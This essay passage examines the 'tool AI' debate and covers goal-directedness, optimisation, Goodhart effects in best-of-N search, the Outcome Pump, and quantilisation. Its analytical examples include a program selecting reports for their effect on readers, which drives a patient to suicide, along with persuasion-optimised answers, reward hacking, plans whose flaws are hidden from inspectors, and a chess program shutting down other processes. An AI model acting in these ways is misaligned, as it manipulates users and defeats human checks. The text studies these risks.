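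After a dozen answers that they had to take on faith, the users would probably demand plans they could understand, and the designers would add this to the criterion. This would be a large change, because the criterion would now score an explanation's effect on the reader's mind as well as what would happen if someone carried out the plan. The program would have to predict how the reader would react to each possible explanation and choose between them on that basis, so showing text on the screen would become an action selected for its effect on a person.

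Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that there is no way, that the patient will die soon, and that this report is 99.999 per cent reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true. The program selected the report because it was reliable and led to a cheap end to the disease, not because it aimed to harm the patient.

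One reader pointed out that if the program counts the patient's death as a success, it was wrong to report that the disease would not go away. Viliam_Bur replied that the builders might simply have asked for an answer that was technically correct and cheap. The program's report should predict the death without denying that there is a cure, but the example works just as well with that change.

Other criteria also have problems. If the program scores only how good the final outcome is, it may tell the user something false that leads them to bring it about. If it scores how happy the user is, it may try to persuade them to take drugs. Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English because it leaves out the details that determine whether the program is safe. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

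### How much the reply proves

The disease example does not apply to Karnofsky's program as he wrote it. It picks an action by scoring the predicted results of taking that action, and produces the report afterwards. A commenter argued similarly that a tool-like design would choose an answer separately from choosing how to present it, so the harmful behaviour would appear only if somebody programmed it in.

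Yudkowsky argues that somebody would put the report into the criterion, because a fixed display would keep producing answers that nobody could follow. But designers could instead keep the fixed display and refuse to act on any plan they did not understand. That would make the tool less useful, perhaps much less, since the plans that people can't follow may include the best ones. People who don't see the danger of putting the report into the criterion may be unwilling to accept that loss.

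Other commenters thought Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky covered too few machines. One took him to be arguing that most possible tools were not worth looking into because a small subset would be dangerous. This commenter wrote that a real answer to Karnofsky would have to show that every interestingly powerful tool, including Google Maps, was secretly an agent. Another pointed out that automated theorem provers had already found results that people had not, and suggested that similar systems might solve problems like the Rubik's Cube without doing research the way people do or rewriting their own code. A third asked how anybody knew that the dangerous subset was small, which was also a fair question because nobody had built the tools they were arguing about.

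The reply shows that "only make suggestions" is not a specification, because a designer also has to say what the program scores and whether the score includes the effect of its own words. It does not show that every powerful tool must be an agent. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that thinking itself requires goals, but this reply rests on different grounds. It also does not show that a human check is worthless. He wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a person approves a machine's suggestion, but had not made much progress in stating it precisely.

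### Karnofsky's responses

In the comments under the reply, Karnofsky tried to provide some of the precision that Yudkowsky had asked for, using AIXI as his example. He proposed four steps:

1. Write a program that computes AIXI's best policy, meaning its plan for what to do in every situation, and prints the policy in readable form without carrying it out. Fixed procedures with no goal of their own would do the printing and answer questions about the policy's effects.
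2. Examine the policy. If it looks destructive, change the program, for example by adjusting the criterion, and run it again.
3. When a policy looks safe and desirable, carry it out by some means other than AIXI.
4. Repeat this until the program reliably produces good policies, and only then consider automating more of the process.

He thought this would be better than developing a complete theory of safe goals beforehand, because people could learn from experiments.

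Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not serve as such a tool. It predicts its inputs by combining a vast number of possible programs, and nobody would know what the representations in those programs referred to. Its criterion also applies only to the data it receives, so nobody could ask it to improve anything in the outside world. Another commenter thought he had exaggerated the first problem, since people could examine the programs or look at samples of the futures they predicted.

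His objection to the question-answering procedure applies to tools much more widely. Suppose one of two plans for rescuing someone's grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection. If the program has no information that the music matters to her, it may omit the loss when asked about the plan's effects. If it lists every effect, the list will be too long to read. To pick out the effects worth mentioning, it needs a model of what people care about, and building that is a large part of the problem Karnofsky hoped to avoid. The user in the suffering example could see that one plan killed everybody, but here the user might approve the worse plan because the program's output showed nothing wrong with it.

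A reader of Karnofsky's essay raised the related worry that showing the score of each option doesn't help someone who suspects the scoring is faulty. A program that could describe the consequences in plain language would itself need to be very intelligent, and its users would have no similar explanation of how it produced those descriptions.

Karnofsky agreed that these problems were not trivial, but said that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome them. He would learn nothing from a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but he can learn what he needs to know about a route from the map on the screen. Developers had consistently built displays like this, and had tested and improved their programs rather than trying to prove on paper that they were safe before running them. This approach seemed to him faster and safer, and he asked why it should stop working for AGI.

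Yudkowsky distrusted the analogy with Google Maps, because people can find an analogy for almost any conclusion about AI. Google Maps is also far simpler than a brain. As a harder case, he offered the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and users would struggle to find out why it predicted they would enjoy a film. He did plan to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, but he expected this to be very hard, possibly 30 per cent of the total difficulty.

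Karnofsky accepted that AGI might need a very different approach from normal software, but he didn't see why that favoured proving safety in advance. He guessed that the Netflix Prize winners had good ways of seeing why their system made its recommendations, and he asked for detailed examples of existing algorithms for which the tool approach had failed. Another commenter suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software, whose developers put great effort into proof before use. Someone else pointed out that a cryptographic system can fail even after a hundred researchers have checked the proof. For example, the proof may ignore the time a real computer takes to run the calculation, which an attacker can use to work out the secret key. Testing is therefore necessary even where proof is possible.

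Later developments support Karnofsky's argument only in part. Developers of language models can still decide whether to connect a model to anything that acts, so the step he most wanted to leave out remains optional. But he assumed that programmers would write the calculation and the report as separate pieces of code. In a language model, one trained network produces both the recommendation and the explanation, and no programmer wrote either part. Its developers can't use the code of a `report` function to show that the reader's reaction played no part in the output. The network may still have no goals, but developers can't establish that just by leaving out a line of code.

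## What it means for an optimiser to have no goals

Developers might be able to show by testing that a language model has no goals, but they would first have to decide what counts as a goal. People in this dispute use the word in at least three senses, and a system can have a goal in one sense but not in the others.

### Three meanings of "goal"

Some people use "goal" to mean only a *criterion*, the score by which a search ranks its candidates. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, the researcher Evan Hubinger said that when a model searches a large space and selects by some criterion, the criterion becomes "an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into satisfying it. This is a good reason to care what the criterion is, but a program that draws up timetables also has a goal in this sense.

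Omohundro's argument about the chess robot depends on the robot having a preference about how the world turns out, not just a criterion. Here, *goal* on its own will continue to mean such a preference.

People also say that a system has a goal when they mean only that it behaves as if it had one, which can be called an *ascribed goal*. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

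One way to tell a goal from a criterion is to change the consequences of a system's output, tell the system about the change, and see whether its output changes. Suppose all the drivers in a town start doing the opposite of whatever their route planner recommends. A planner with the goal of getting them to their destinations early would start recommending slow routes. An ordinary planner would keep recommending fast ones, because it scores the routes and not the effect of displaying them.

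| System | Criterion | Goal | Ascribed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None, because it compares one reading with a set temperature and never ranks candidates | No | Keeping the room at 20°C |
| Route planner | Journey time | No | Getting drivers there quickly, if they follow its advice |
| Chess engine | Estimated strength of the position that each move leads to | Only about the game | Winning |
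| Protein-structure predictor | In training, how far its predicted shapes are from measured ones; in use, perhaps none | No sign of one | Adds little to "it outputs the likely shape" |
| Language model | In training, predicting text and earning good ratings; in use, unknown | Disputed | Often whatever the prompt asks for |

The thermostat does act on the world, but it does not choose actions for their effects. It follows a rule that normally keeps the room warm. If an electrician rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder. The chess engine chooses moves for their effects, including the opponent's replies, but it evaluates only effects on the board, so it would play the same winning move even if its owner planned to scrap the computer after the game.

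A language model is much harder to classify. If someone asks it to persuade a reader and adds that this reader always does the opposite of what people advise, the model may well change its text accordingly, which would pass the test. However, it might be pursuing the goal only while that goal is in the prompt, or imitating how a person with that goal would write.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that the word "optimiser" covers two very different kinds of process. *Selection* works on candidates that a system can produce and score directly. A timetable program can try a draft, count the clashes, throw it away and try another. A bad draft uses some computing time but does not make later drafts worse, and only the final one matters. *Control* steers a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and adjusts its flight, and it cannot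 fly the same path again to test a different turn. Each adjustment affects both the result and the choices available later.

Yudkowsky had measured the power of an optimiser by how small a target it hits in a space of possibilities. This measure is fairly easy to apply to selection. A SAT solver, for example, searches for values of true-or-false variables that together meet every condition in a set. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If only one combination works and the solver finds it, it has hit a very small target. To apply the measure to the missile, somebody would first have to decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided one would have looked like.

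Selectors of this kind are already widely used. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on optimisation, notes that security researchers use SAT solvers to find vulnerabilities in large programs, and that companies routinely solve logistics problems with millions of variables. But a system can be very good at selecting without controlling anything outside itself. If somebody deletes a solver's solution, the solver does nothing about it. A thermostat, which has almost no power as an optimiser, will turn the heating back on if somebody opens a window.

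Selection and control often occur together, though. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each real game well and can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations, which is selection. Demski thought the best known way to build a powerful controller was to put a search inside it. The controller succeeds or fails in the real environment, but its search can only be as good as its model of that environment. Selection can also produce a controller, as when engineers use simulated trials to train a network to steer a robot.

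Some cases fit neither category neatly. One is a gambler facing a row of slot machines with different, fixed odds. Pulling one lever does not change what the others will pay, which is typical of selection, but the gambler keeps every win and loss, which is typical of control. Demski considered whether "selection" and "control" describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system, and ended up "still somewhat confused".

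### Does thinking need goals?

Yudkowsky's argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* that even a question-answerer needs goals runs as follows:

1. An oracle cannot examine every possible answer to a hard question, so it has to choose what to compute.
2. To choose well, it has to direct its computation towards something, namely good answers.
3. A strong oracle therefore has the goal of answering questions, which gives it subgoals such as finding efficient methods, acquiring information and improving its own code.

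He thought people overlooked this because answering a question can feel effortless. Someone who says it is half past seven is not aware of wanting anything, but they did want to answer, and they looked at a watch they had bought to tell the time.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and Demski's analysis gives some support to the second. A clever search selects which candidate to examine next, and each examination uses computing time it cannot recover, so in that respect the search contains a small controller. Some algorithms build a model of where good candidates are likely to be and use it to choose where to look.

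But this controller directs only the search. A chess program with one second left may use it to examine the most promising line of play. It doesn't compare this with getting a faster computer, because that isn't among the options it ranks and its model contains only chess positions. A goal about computing could become a goal about the world only if the system's options included actions with effects outside the computation and it chose among them by predicting those effects.

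Some of the subgoals Yudkowsky lists involve acting in the world, and others do not. A system can look for an efficient method without considering anything outside its own memory. But an oracle that can order an experiment or question people to acquire information would be choosing actions in the world for what it would learn from them. Karnofsky's tool does not make such choices, because it takes its data as fixed. The argument therefore applies to an oracle that does its own research, but not to every machine that answers hard questions.

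The SAT solver also does the kind of strong optimisation that Yudkowsky said an oracle would need. Such optimisation may still produce an answer that harms whoever uses it, but that is a different danger from a machine with plans of its own.

A program's computation can also affect things outside the program. One hypothetical case from this debate involves a chess program that learns from experience how widely to search. Suppose it runs on a computer that closes other programs when memory runs short. A very wide search early in the game would trigger this and free memory for later moves, so the program would win more often and training would strengthen the habit. The program would have learned to shut down other programs without representing them. Since it would do this harm without having a goal about the world, looking for such a goal would not reveal the problem.

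Some people responded to Yudkowsky by suggesting an oracle whose goal was to have no effect on the world except through its answers. He replied that no computer could achieve this, because even a spinning hard drive slightly moves objects outside the room, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. This is a good objection to giving a system that goal. A system without preferences also has physical effects, but it doesn't rank its outputs by them, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Yudkowsky thought that specifying such a goal properly would be a large part of the problem that people hoped an oracle would avoid, but he didn't claim that building an oracle was impossible.

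### Must a rational system maximise utility?

There is also a more general argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will have goals, whatever its makers intend, based on what writers on AI call coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny each time to exchange a drink for one they prefer. After three exchanges they have the drink they began with and are threepence poorer. Mathematicians have shown that if choices avoid such inconsistencies and obey a few further rules about gambles, a *utility function* can describe them. This function gives each outcome a number, and the chooser always picks the option with the highest expected value, the average of those numbers weighted by probability.

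The argument continues that a superintelligence would not make mistakes that people could spot, so it would maximise expected utility, and that a powerful maximiser is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong. If the argument were sound, it would apply to tools as much as to any other machine.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed it in 2018. He pointed out that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. Take a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. Define a function that gives 1 whenever the robot does what it in fact does after a given history of the world, and 0 whenever it does anything else:

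`U(history, action) = 1 if the robot takes that action after that history, otherwise 0`

The robot maximises this function perfectly, as any system would maximise a function written to match its behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a post written in reply, restates Shah's argument that maximising a utility function does not imply goal-directed behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. The post accepts this argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between maximising a utility function and being goal-directed.

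Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agreed that coherence rules out no behaviour, but thought it could still make some behaviour more likely. A system that looks coherent from outside may be in conflict inside. She compared this to two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are, while the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

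Grace's example of a machine is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership. It accepts a basic membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the $5 one. An outside observer could invent a utility function that fits all three choices. But if the assistant actually prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to correct the way it chooses. Its makers also have a reason to correct it, and a less wasteful rival may replace it. Grace expected that such corrections would usually make a system better at pursuing its existing preferences, and would only rarely turn it into something like the twitching robot.

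This is a good reply to anyone who uses Shah's argument to show that advanced AI probably won't have goals. It is a weaker objection to the tool proposal, because the pressure Grace describes acts mainly on systems that already have preferences. She wrote that if a system has nothing like preferences, coherence arguments do not obviously apply to it, although a mismatch between its behaviour and what its makers want could have a similar effect. She also accepted that people might deliberately build a coherent system that does not pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour.

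Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace noted that people are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. Other theorems are meant to show that artificial agents will tend to seek power. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that the leading ones face five challenges. Even if they survive these, a theorem about agents cannot show that a given search program is an agent.

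### A measure of goal-directedness

If every behaviour fits some utility function, researchers need a way to tell when a goal is a good explanation and when it merely fits. MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A researcher chooses a utility function U and asks how well a system's behaviour can be predicted on the assumption that it is pursuing U with some degree of skill. For each level of success at U, the method takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little else as possible. It then compares the best of these predictions with a blind guess:

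`MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]`

In this formula, `d` is a decision, `s` is the situation in which the system makes it, and `n` is the number of options. `π′` is one of the predictions, so `π′(d | s)` is the probability it gives to `d` in `s`. `Σ` sums over the decisions, and `E` averages over what the system actually does.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction also gives an 80 per cent chance of going towards the cheese. Using natural logarithms, its average score is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is −0.50. A blind guess scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice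 between two options. A mouse that always ran away from it would score the same, because the measure depends only on how predictable the behaviour is in terms of U. A mouse that moved at random would score zero, as would one whose movements made no difference to whether it got the cheese.

Shah's twitching robot is a problem for this measure too. If U can depend on a system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting researchers choose a U that depends only on other things, such as where the cheese ends up. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative, for the same reason.

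The result still depends heavily on the choice of U, and it describes a goal ascribed to the system. Suppose U is how early drivers arrive. A route planner that always displays the fastest route would get the maximum score in a town where everyone follows its advice and zero in a town where everyone ignores it, though the program is the same in both. To find out whether the planner has a goal, researchers would have to change the effects of its advice and see whether it adapts. MacDermott and colleagues suggested that interventions like this might separate a system's true goals from ones that only happen to predict its behaviour. They also thought that examining a system's internals might eventually work better than observing its behaviour, but considered that approach too immature in 2024.

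### Tests on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that somebody gives it. They compared its actual performance with random behaviour and with the best it could do given its abilities:

`goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (best with its abilities − random)`

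In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent. The researchers separately tested how well each model could estimate a block's height, and used this to calculate how tall its towers would be if it used that ability fully. The score was the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the model achieved. In a hypothetical example where random choices gave towers of 15 centimetres and full use of the model's ability would give 19, a model that managed 18 would score 0.75.

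The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, on models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that are now old. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger job, and prompts urging them to try harder helped only a little. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to use abilities the models had, but combining steps may be a separate ability that tests of the individual steps would have missed. Either way, a model with a poor score was still pursuing its instructions, though less thoroughly than it could have, so the score did not make it a tool.

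*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined tests of behaviour with attempts to read goal-related information from inside a model as it moved around a grid. The model's behaviour held up when the researchers transformed the grid without making the task harder, and when the model had to reach an intermediate goal first. But harder tasks affected its behaviour, as did irrelevant features that looked like goals. Such distractions make it hard to tell which goal, if any, explains what the model did.

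Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside Qwen-2.5-Coder, a language model for programming. They gave it coding jobs with two to four steps, such as checking a list for palindromes, and examined its internal activity just before it began each step. They identified 122 attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. They could get a correct description of the coming step from the output of these heads alone about 60 per cent of the time at the end of the previous line, and over 90 per cent of the time slightly later, three tokens (short pieces of text) before the step's code began. When they copied the same activity into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same step in that language.

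So this model represents what it is about to do separately from how it will do it, and this representation guides the words it picks. Sen Sharma and colleagues count this as a goal, but their definition does not require a preference about the world. The steps came from the prompt, and the evidence suggests that the model keeps rereading them there instead of carrying them forward. The researchers could redirect the model to a different step by changing, halfway through a step, what its attention heads read from the task description. The model followed the new instruction, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have had a reason to guard its goal against such a change. Models of this size also do not reliably persist with a step when they meet an unexpected obstacle. However, these were short coding exercises, which are a poor guide to what a much larger model might do over hours of independent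 work.

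## How an answer can be dangerous when nothing intends harm

Suppose somebody proved that a powerful search program had no goals. It would have no reason to resist an off switch or to slant its answers. People who relied on those answers could still come to serious harm, and the argument for this has four premises:

1. A strong search finds outputs very different from anything people have considered.
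2. The criterion that ranks the outputs leaves out much that people care about.
3. People cannot always see what is wrong with an output.
4. They act on it anyway.

If all four premises hold, people will sometimes carry out a plan that does very well on the criterion but very badly on something the criterion left out. None of the premises requires the system to have a goal, so showing that a tool has no goals would not answer the argument.

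Google Maps already meets the last three premises, yet it usually does little harm. It may not account for how frightening a road is to drive on, and drivers follow its directions without checking them, but every route it can suggest is made of roads that people already use. The argument is worrying because of the first premise.

### The Outcome Pump

The best-known illustration of the second premise is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) that contains a tiny time machine and has no mind. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time unless that outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the coin comes up heads. The user can also grade outcomes, so that the device is less likely to reset time after a better one.

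A man in a wheelchair has an Outcome Pump in his pocket when his mother is trapped in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The makers programmed the device to avoid almost any future in which the user presses its Emergency Regret Button. As the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him. This future scores very well because his mother is far from the building and nobody has pressed the button.

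If the man had ruled out explosions, his mother might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Each correction removes one bad way of reaching the outcome and leaves all the others. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

In 2024 he added a note to the essay because people were citing it as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding what people want. He denied this. The essay was about how much information it takes to describe what people value, and therefore how much someone would have to get into a machine for it to value the same things.

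The Outcome Pump brings the outcome about directly, whereas a tool would display the plan first, and a man who read that the gas main was going to explode would choose another plan. So the story supports the second premise but does little to support the third and fourth. The story also gives the man only a few seconds to write his criterion. Developers can now train a scoring program on thousands of human judgements, and such a program would probably give the explosion a very low score. But it would still misjudge some answers, and a strong search tends to pick out those answers.

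### Dangerous plans and stronger search

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Bostrom's warning about tools, from his 2014 book, that dangerous "creative" plans "come into view" once the software's abilities are high enough. A weaker search would miss these plans because they are hard to find, so a tool could have a perfect safety record until somebody ran the same program on a faster computer.

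Ordinary searches already produce harmless versions of such plans. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several. When researchers evolved simulated creatures to move as fast as possible, some grew large legs and fell over, which counted as speed. Others, which were supposed to swim or walk, gained free energy from errors in how the simulator handled collisions. The evolutionary process found these gaps in the criterion without any intent, by varying designs and keeping the ones with the highest scores.

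When the researchers saw a simulated creature fall over, they could change the criterion and start again. That is much harder with a plan for a national economy or a drug that causes harm only after several years.

### What selection does to errors

A simple calculation shows why a score can be accurate on average and still mislead people about the winning answer. Suppose a program generates many answers and gives each a score S, which is the answer's true quality V plus an error X:

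`S = V + X`

Suppose also that V and X are independent, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero across all the answers.

The answer with the highest score is not a typical one, however. It may have come top because it is good or because the program overrated it. Since quality and error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

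`E[V | S = s] = s / 2`

The remaining question is how high the top score will be. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a standard approximation for the largest of m draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ:

`largest ≈ σ × ( L − (ln ln m + ln 4π) / (2L) ), where L = √(2 ln m)`

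The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the formula gives about 4.4 for a thousand answers and 6.7 for a million. The true averages are slightly higher, at 4.6 and 6.9.

| Answers searched | Average score of the winner | True quality of the winner | Error in its score | Highest true quality among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
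| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More searching finds better answers, but the error in the winner's score grows just as quickly. The program overrates only about one answer in 3,400 by 3.4 or more, so developers who checked its scores on a few hundred random answers would probably not see an error as large as the winner's.

Under these assumptions, the winner is worse than its score suggests, but not disastrous. It is still well above average, and a user who knew how the errors behaved could correct its score by halving it. The outlook is worse if very large errors are more common than the bell curve allows.

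Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are not especially rare. Wealth is heavy-tailed and height is not. Two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall, but two people with a combined fortune of two billion dollars are probably a billionaire and somebody with ordinary savings. In the same way, if a program's errors are heavy-tailed, an answer with an enormous score is probably an ordinary answer with an enormous error.

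Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They considered a search that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold, and studied how the true quality of those answers changes as the threshold rises. If the scoring errors are independent of true quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the quality of the selected answers falls back to the average for all answers, so the search gains nothing however high the scores go. If errors become rare fast enough as they get larger, true quality rises without limit, provided that answers can be arbitrarily good.

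Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to two real reward models, which are programs that score a language model's text. In two of their three tests the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and the third was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers thought that errors in practice were probably not independent of quality, and that future scoring methods might have heavy-tailed errors.

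Even in the heavy-tailed case, the selected answer is only as good as an average one. For more searching to make things actively worse, the errors have to favour bad answers. Yano and colleagues analysed a case in which every answer is either correct or wrong. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. If the program generates only a few answers, the higher average usually decides the winner. If it generates very many, the winner comes from the extreme end of the range, where the more variable group dominates. The changeover comes at roughly this number of answers:

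`n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2 (σw − σc)²) )`

Here μc and μw are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σc and σw are their standard deviations. Suppose correct answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then n* is about 3,000, and searching through far more answers than that makes a wrong answer increasingly likely to get the highest score.

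Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, built a toy simulation with this property. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3 per cent with one candidate to 99.96 per cent with 8,192, while random choice among the answers that passed a safety filter kept it near the original rate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection distorts a model's answers without improving their true quality. It also describes cases in which quality keeps improving, or falls at first and then recovers.

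So stronger search is not always more dangerous. But there is some reason to expect that it is when answers are very unusual, because a scoring program that learned from ordinary answers will probably be least reliable on strange ones. Its scores for them may vary widely for reasons unrelated to their quality.

### When the score is the reader's approval

Suppose the program scores each answer by how convinced a reader will be. In the calculation above, let V stand for how well the evidence supports the answer, and X for everything else that makes text convincing, such as fluency or a confident tone. If the program picks the highest-scoring answer from a million, half of that answer's persuasive force comes from features that have nothing to do with whether it is true. This happens because the program discards the 999,999 less convincing answers, and it requires no intent to persuade anyone.

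The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that readers would find it hard to tell the two sources of conviction apart. But they have one advantage over the gatekeeper of a persuasive genie, which would use all its answers to promote the same aim. The search has no aim to promote, so its errors on different questions need not mislead readers in the same direction, and two separate searches on the same question might produce convincing answers that contradict each other. A careful user could catch some mistakes by comparing them.

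### A power plant that works

An answer can also be dangerous when the score contains no error. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth (2020) imagined a user who asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised. He publishes the plans, and soon everybody has cheap, clean power. But he never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn the design into a bomb. They could, and the model would have told him so if he had asked. Once other people work this out, anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home.

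The request left out a condition that the user would have insisted on if he had thought of it, and the model did not deceive anybody. Wentworth concluded that a system is not safe if its safety depends on a person asking the right questions. People mainly want powerful AI for problems that are too complicated for them, and those are the problems whose dangers they are least likely to foresee. The user cannot withdraw the design once thousands of people have copied it.

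One reader objected that nothing is inherently safe, including a knife. Defenders of tool AI usually claim only that a tool would not work against its user, and this reader wanted an estimate of how likely accidents were and how much harm they would do. Wentworth replied with a story about an aeroplane that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by mistake, until somebody fixed a small rubber wheel to its lever. Designers have to fix a danger only once, but if they leave it to users, every use risks an accident.

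The reader thought this underestimated how much people learn. Accident rates have fallen for centuries, and programmers already use software to find their own mistakes. If the risk falls quickly enough with experience, the total risk can stay small however long people use the system. For example, if the first use carries a 1 per cent risk and each later use carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk over any number of uses is less than 2 per cent. This is a good reply for accidents that people can survive and study, but it helps much less if the first serious accident gives everyone nuclear weapons.

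Another reader pointed out that a model trained on human writing would imitate the inventors who publish their designs. If 99 per cent of the people who invented such a generator noticed the danger and kept quiet, the model would imitate the 1 per cent who missed it.

Wentworth accepted that designers could build a safe tool. Some table saws stop when the blade touches skin, and an AI system could similarly check its own answers for dangers. A reader suggested that the system should question users until it was clear that they understood and approved of the consequences. Such a system would need to know which consequences matter to people, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised with the music collection.

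### Human inspection

Karnofsky's main safeguard is for a person to read the plan before anyone carries it out, but that person would not find the bomb in the power-plant design unless they thought to look for one.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that as people come to trust a tool more, they will check its answers less before acting on them. The essay also reports the researcher Stuart Armstrong's concern that the summary people read of a plan may present it as attractively as possible.

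Inspection can still reduce the risk. Suppose 10 of the program's 1,000 highest-scoring plans are harmful, and an inspector recognises and removes nine of them. If the users pick one of the remaining plans at random, the risk of picking a harmful one falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

Inspection may help less if developers use the inspector's decisions to retrain the program. Retraining should remove many obviously harmful plans, but the score would reward any plan that passes inspection, including a harmful one whose flaw is hard to see. The inspector would then find fewer problems, and developers couldn't tell from this alone whether the plans had become safer or their flaws had become harder to see.

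Inspection works best when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Small trials can also help if any harm appears quickly and affects few people.

### Quantilisation

Another response is to stop taking the answer with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed a method for this called *quantilisation* while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. The method has three steps:

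1. Choose a *base distribution*, which is a range of ordinary plans, each with a probability. One option is the probability that a person would choose that plan.
2. Rank the plans by the criterion.
3. Draw one at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to the original probabilities.

A plan to reduce cancer by spreading some other fatal disease might score very well if the criterion counted only cancer cases. The usual method of picking the highest-scoring plan might select it. A quantiliser rarely would, because hardly anybody would propose it.

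The method comes with a guarantee. The best fraction of plans has a total probability of q. When the program draws only from that fraction, it divides each plan's original probability by q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. No plan can gain more than this:

`Q(plan) ≤ D(plan) / q`

D is the plan's probability in the base distribution, and Q is its probability under quantilisation. Since quantilisation makes no harmful plan more than 1/q times as likely, it raises the total risk of harm by at most the same factor. If q is 1 per cent, a harm that ordinary plans would cause one time in a million can happen at most one time in 10,000. If the program instead drew a million plans from the same distribution and took the best, and the harmful plan had the highest possible score, it would select that plan 63 per cent of the time.

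Under the earlier assumption of normal errors, this safety sacrifices fairly little quality. The best 1 per cent of answers have an average true quality of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the best of a thousand and 3.4 for the best of a million. The loss is much greater when good answers are extremely rare. If only one ordinary plan in a billion contains a cure for some disease, a quantiliser with q at 1 per cent will find it at most once in ten million attempts. To make the cure likely, q would have to be close to one in a billion, and the guarantee would then allow the one-in-a-million harm to happen every time. Quantilisation limits the danger by giving up the first premise, that the search finds outputs far from anything people would consider. Many of the most valuable answers may be among those outputs.

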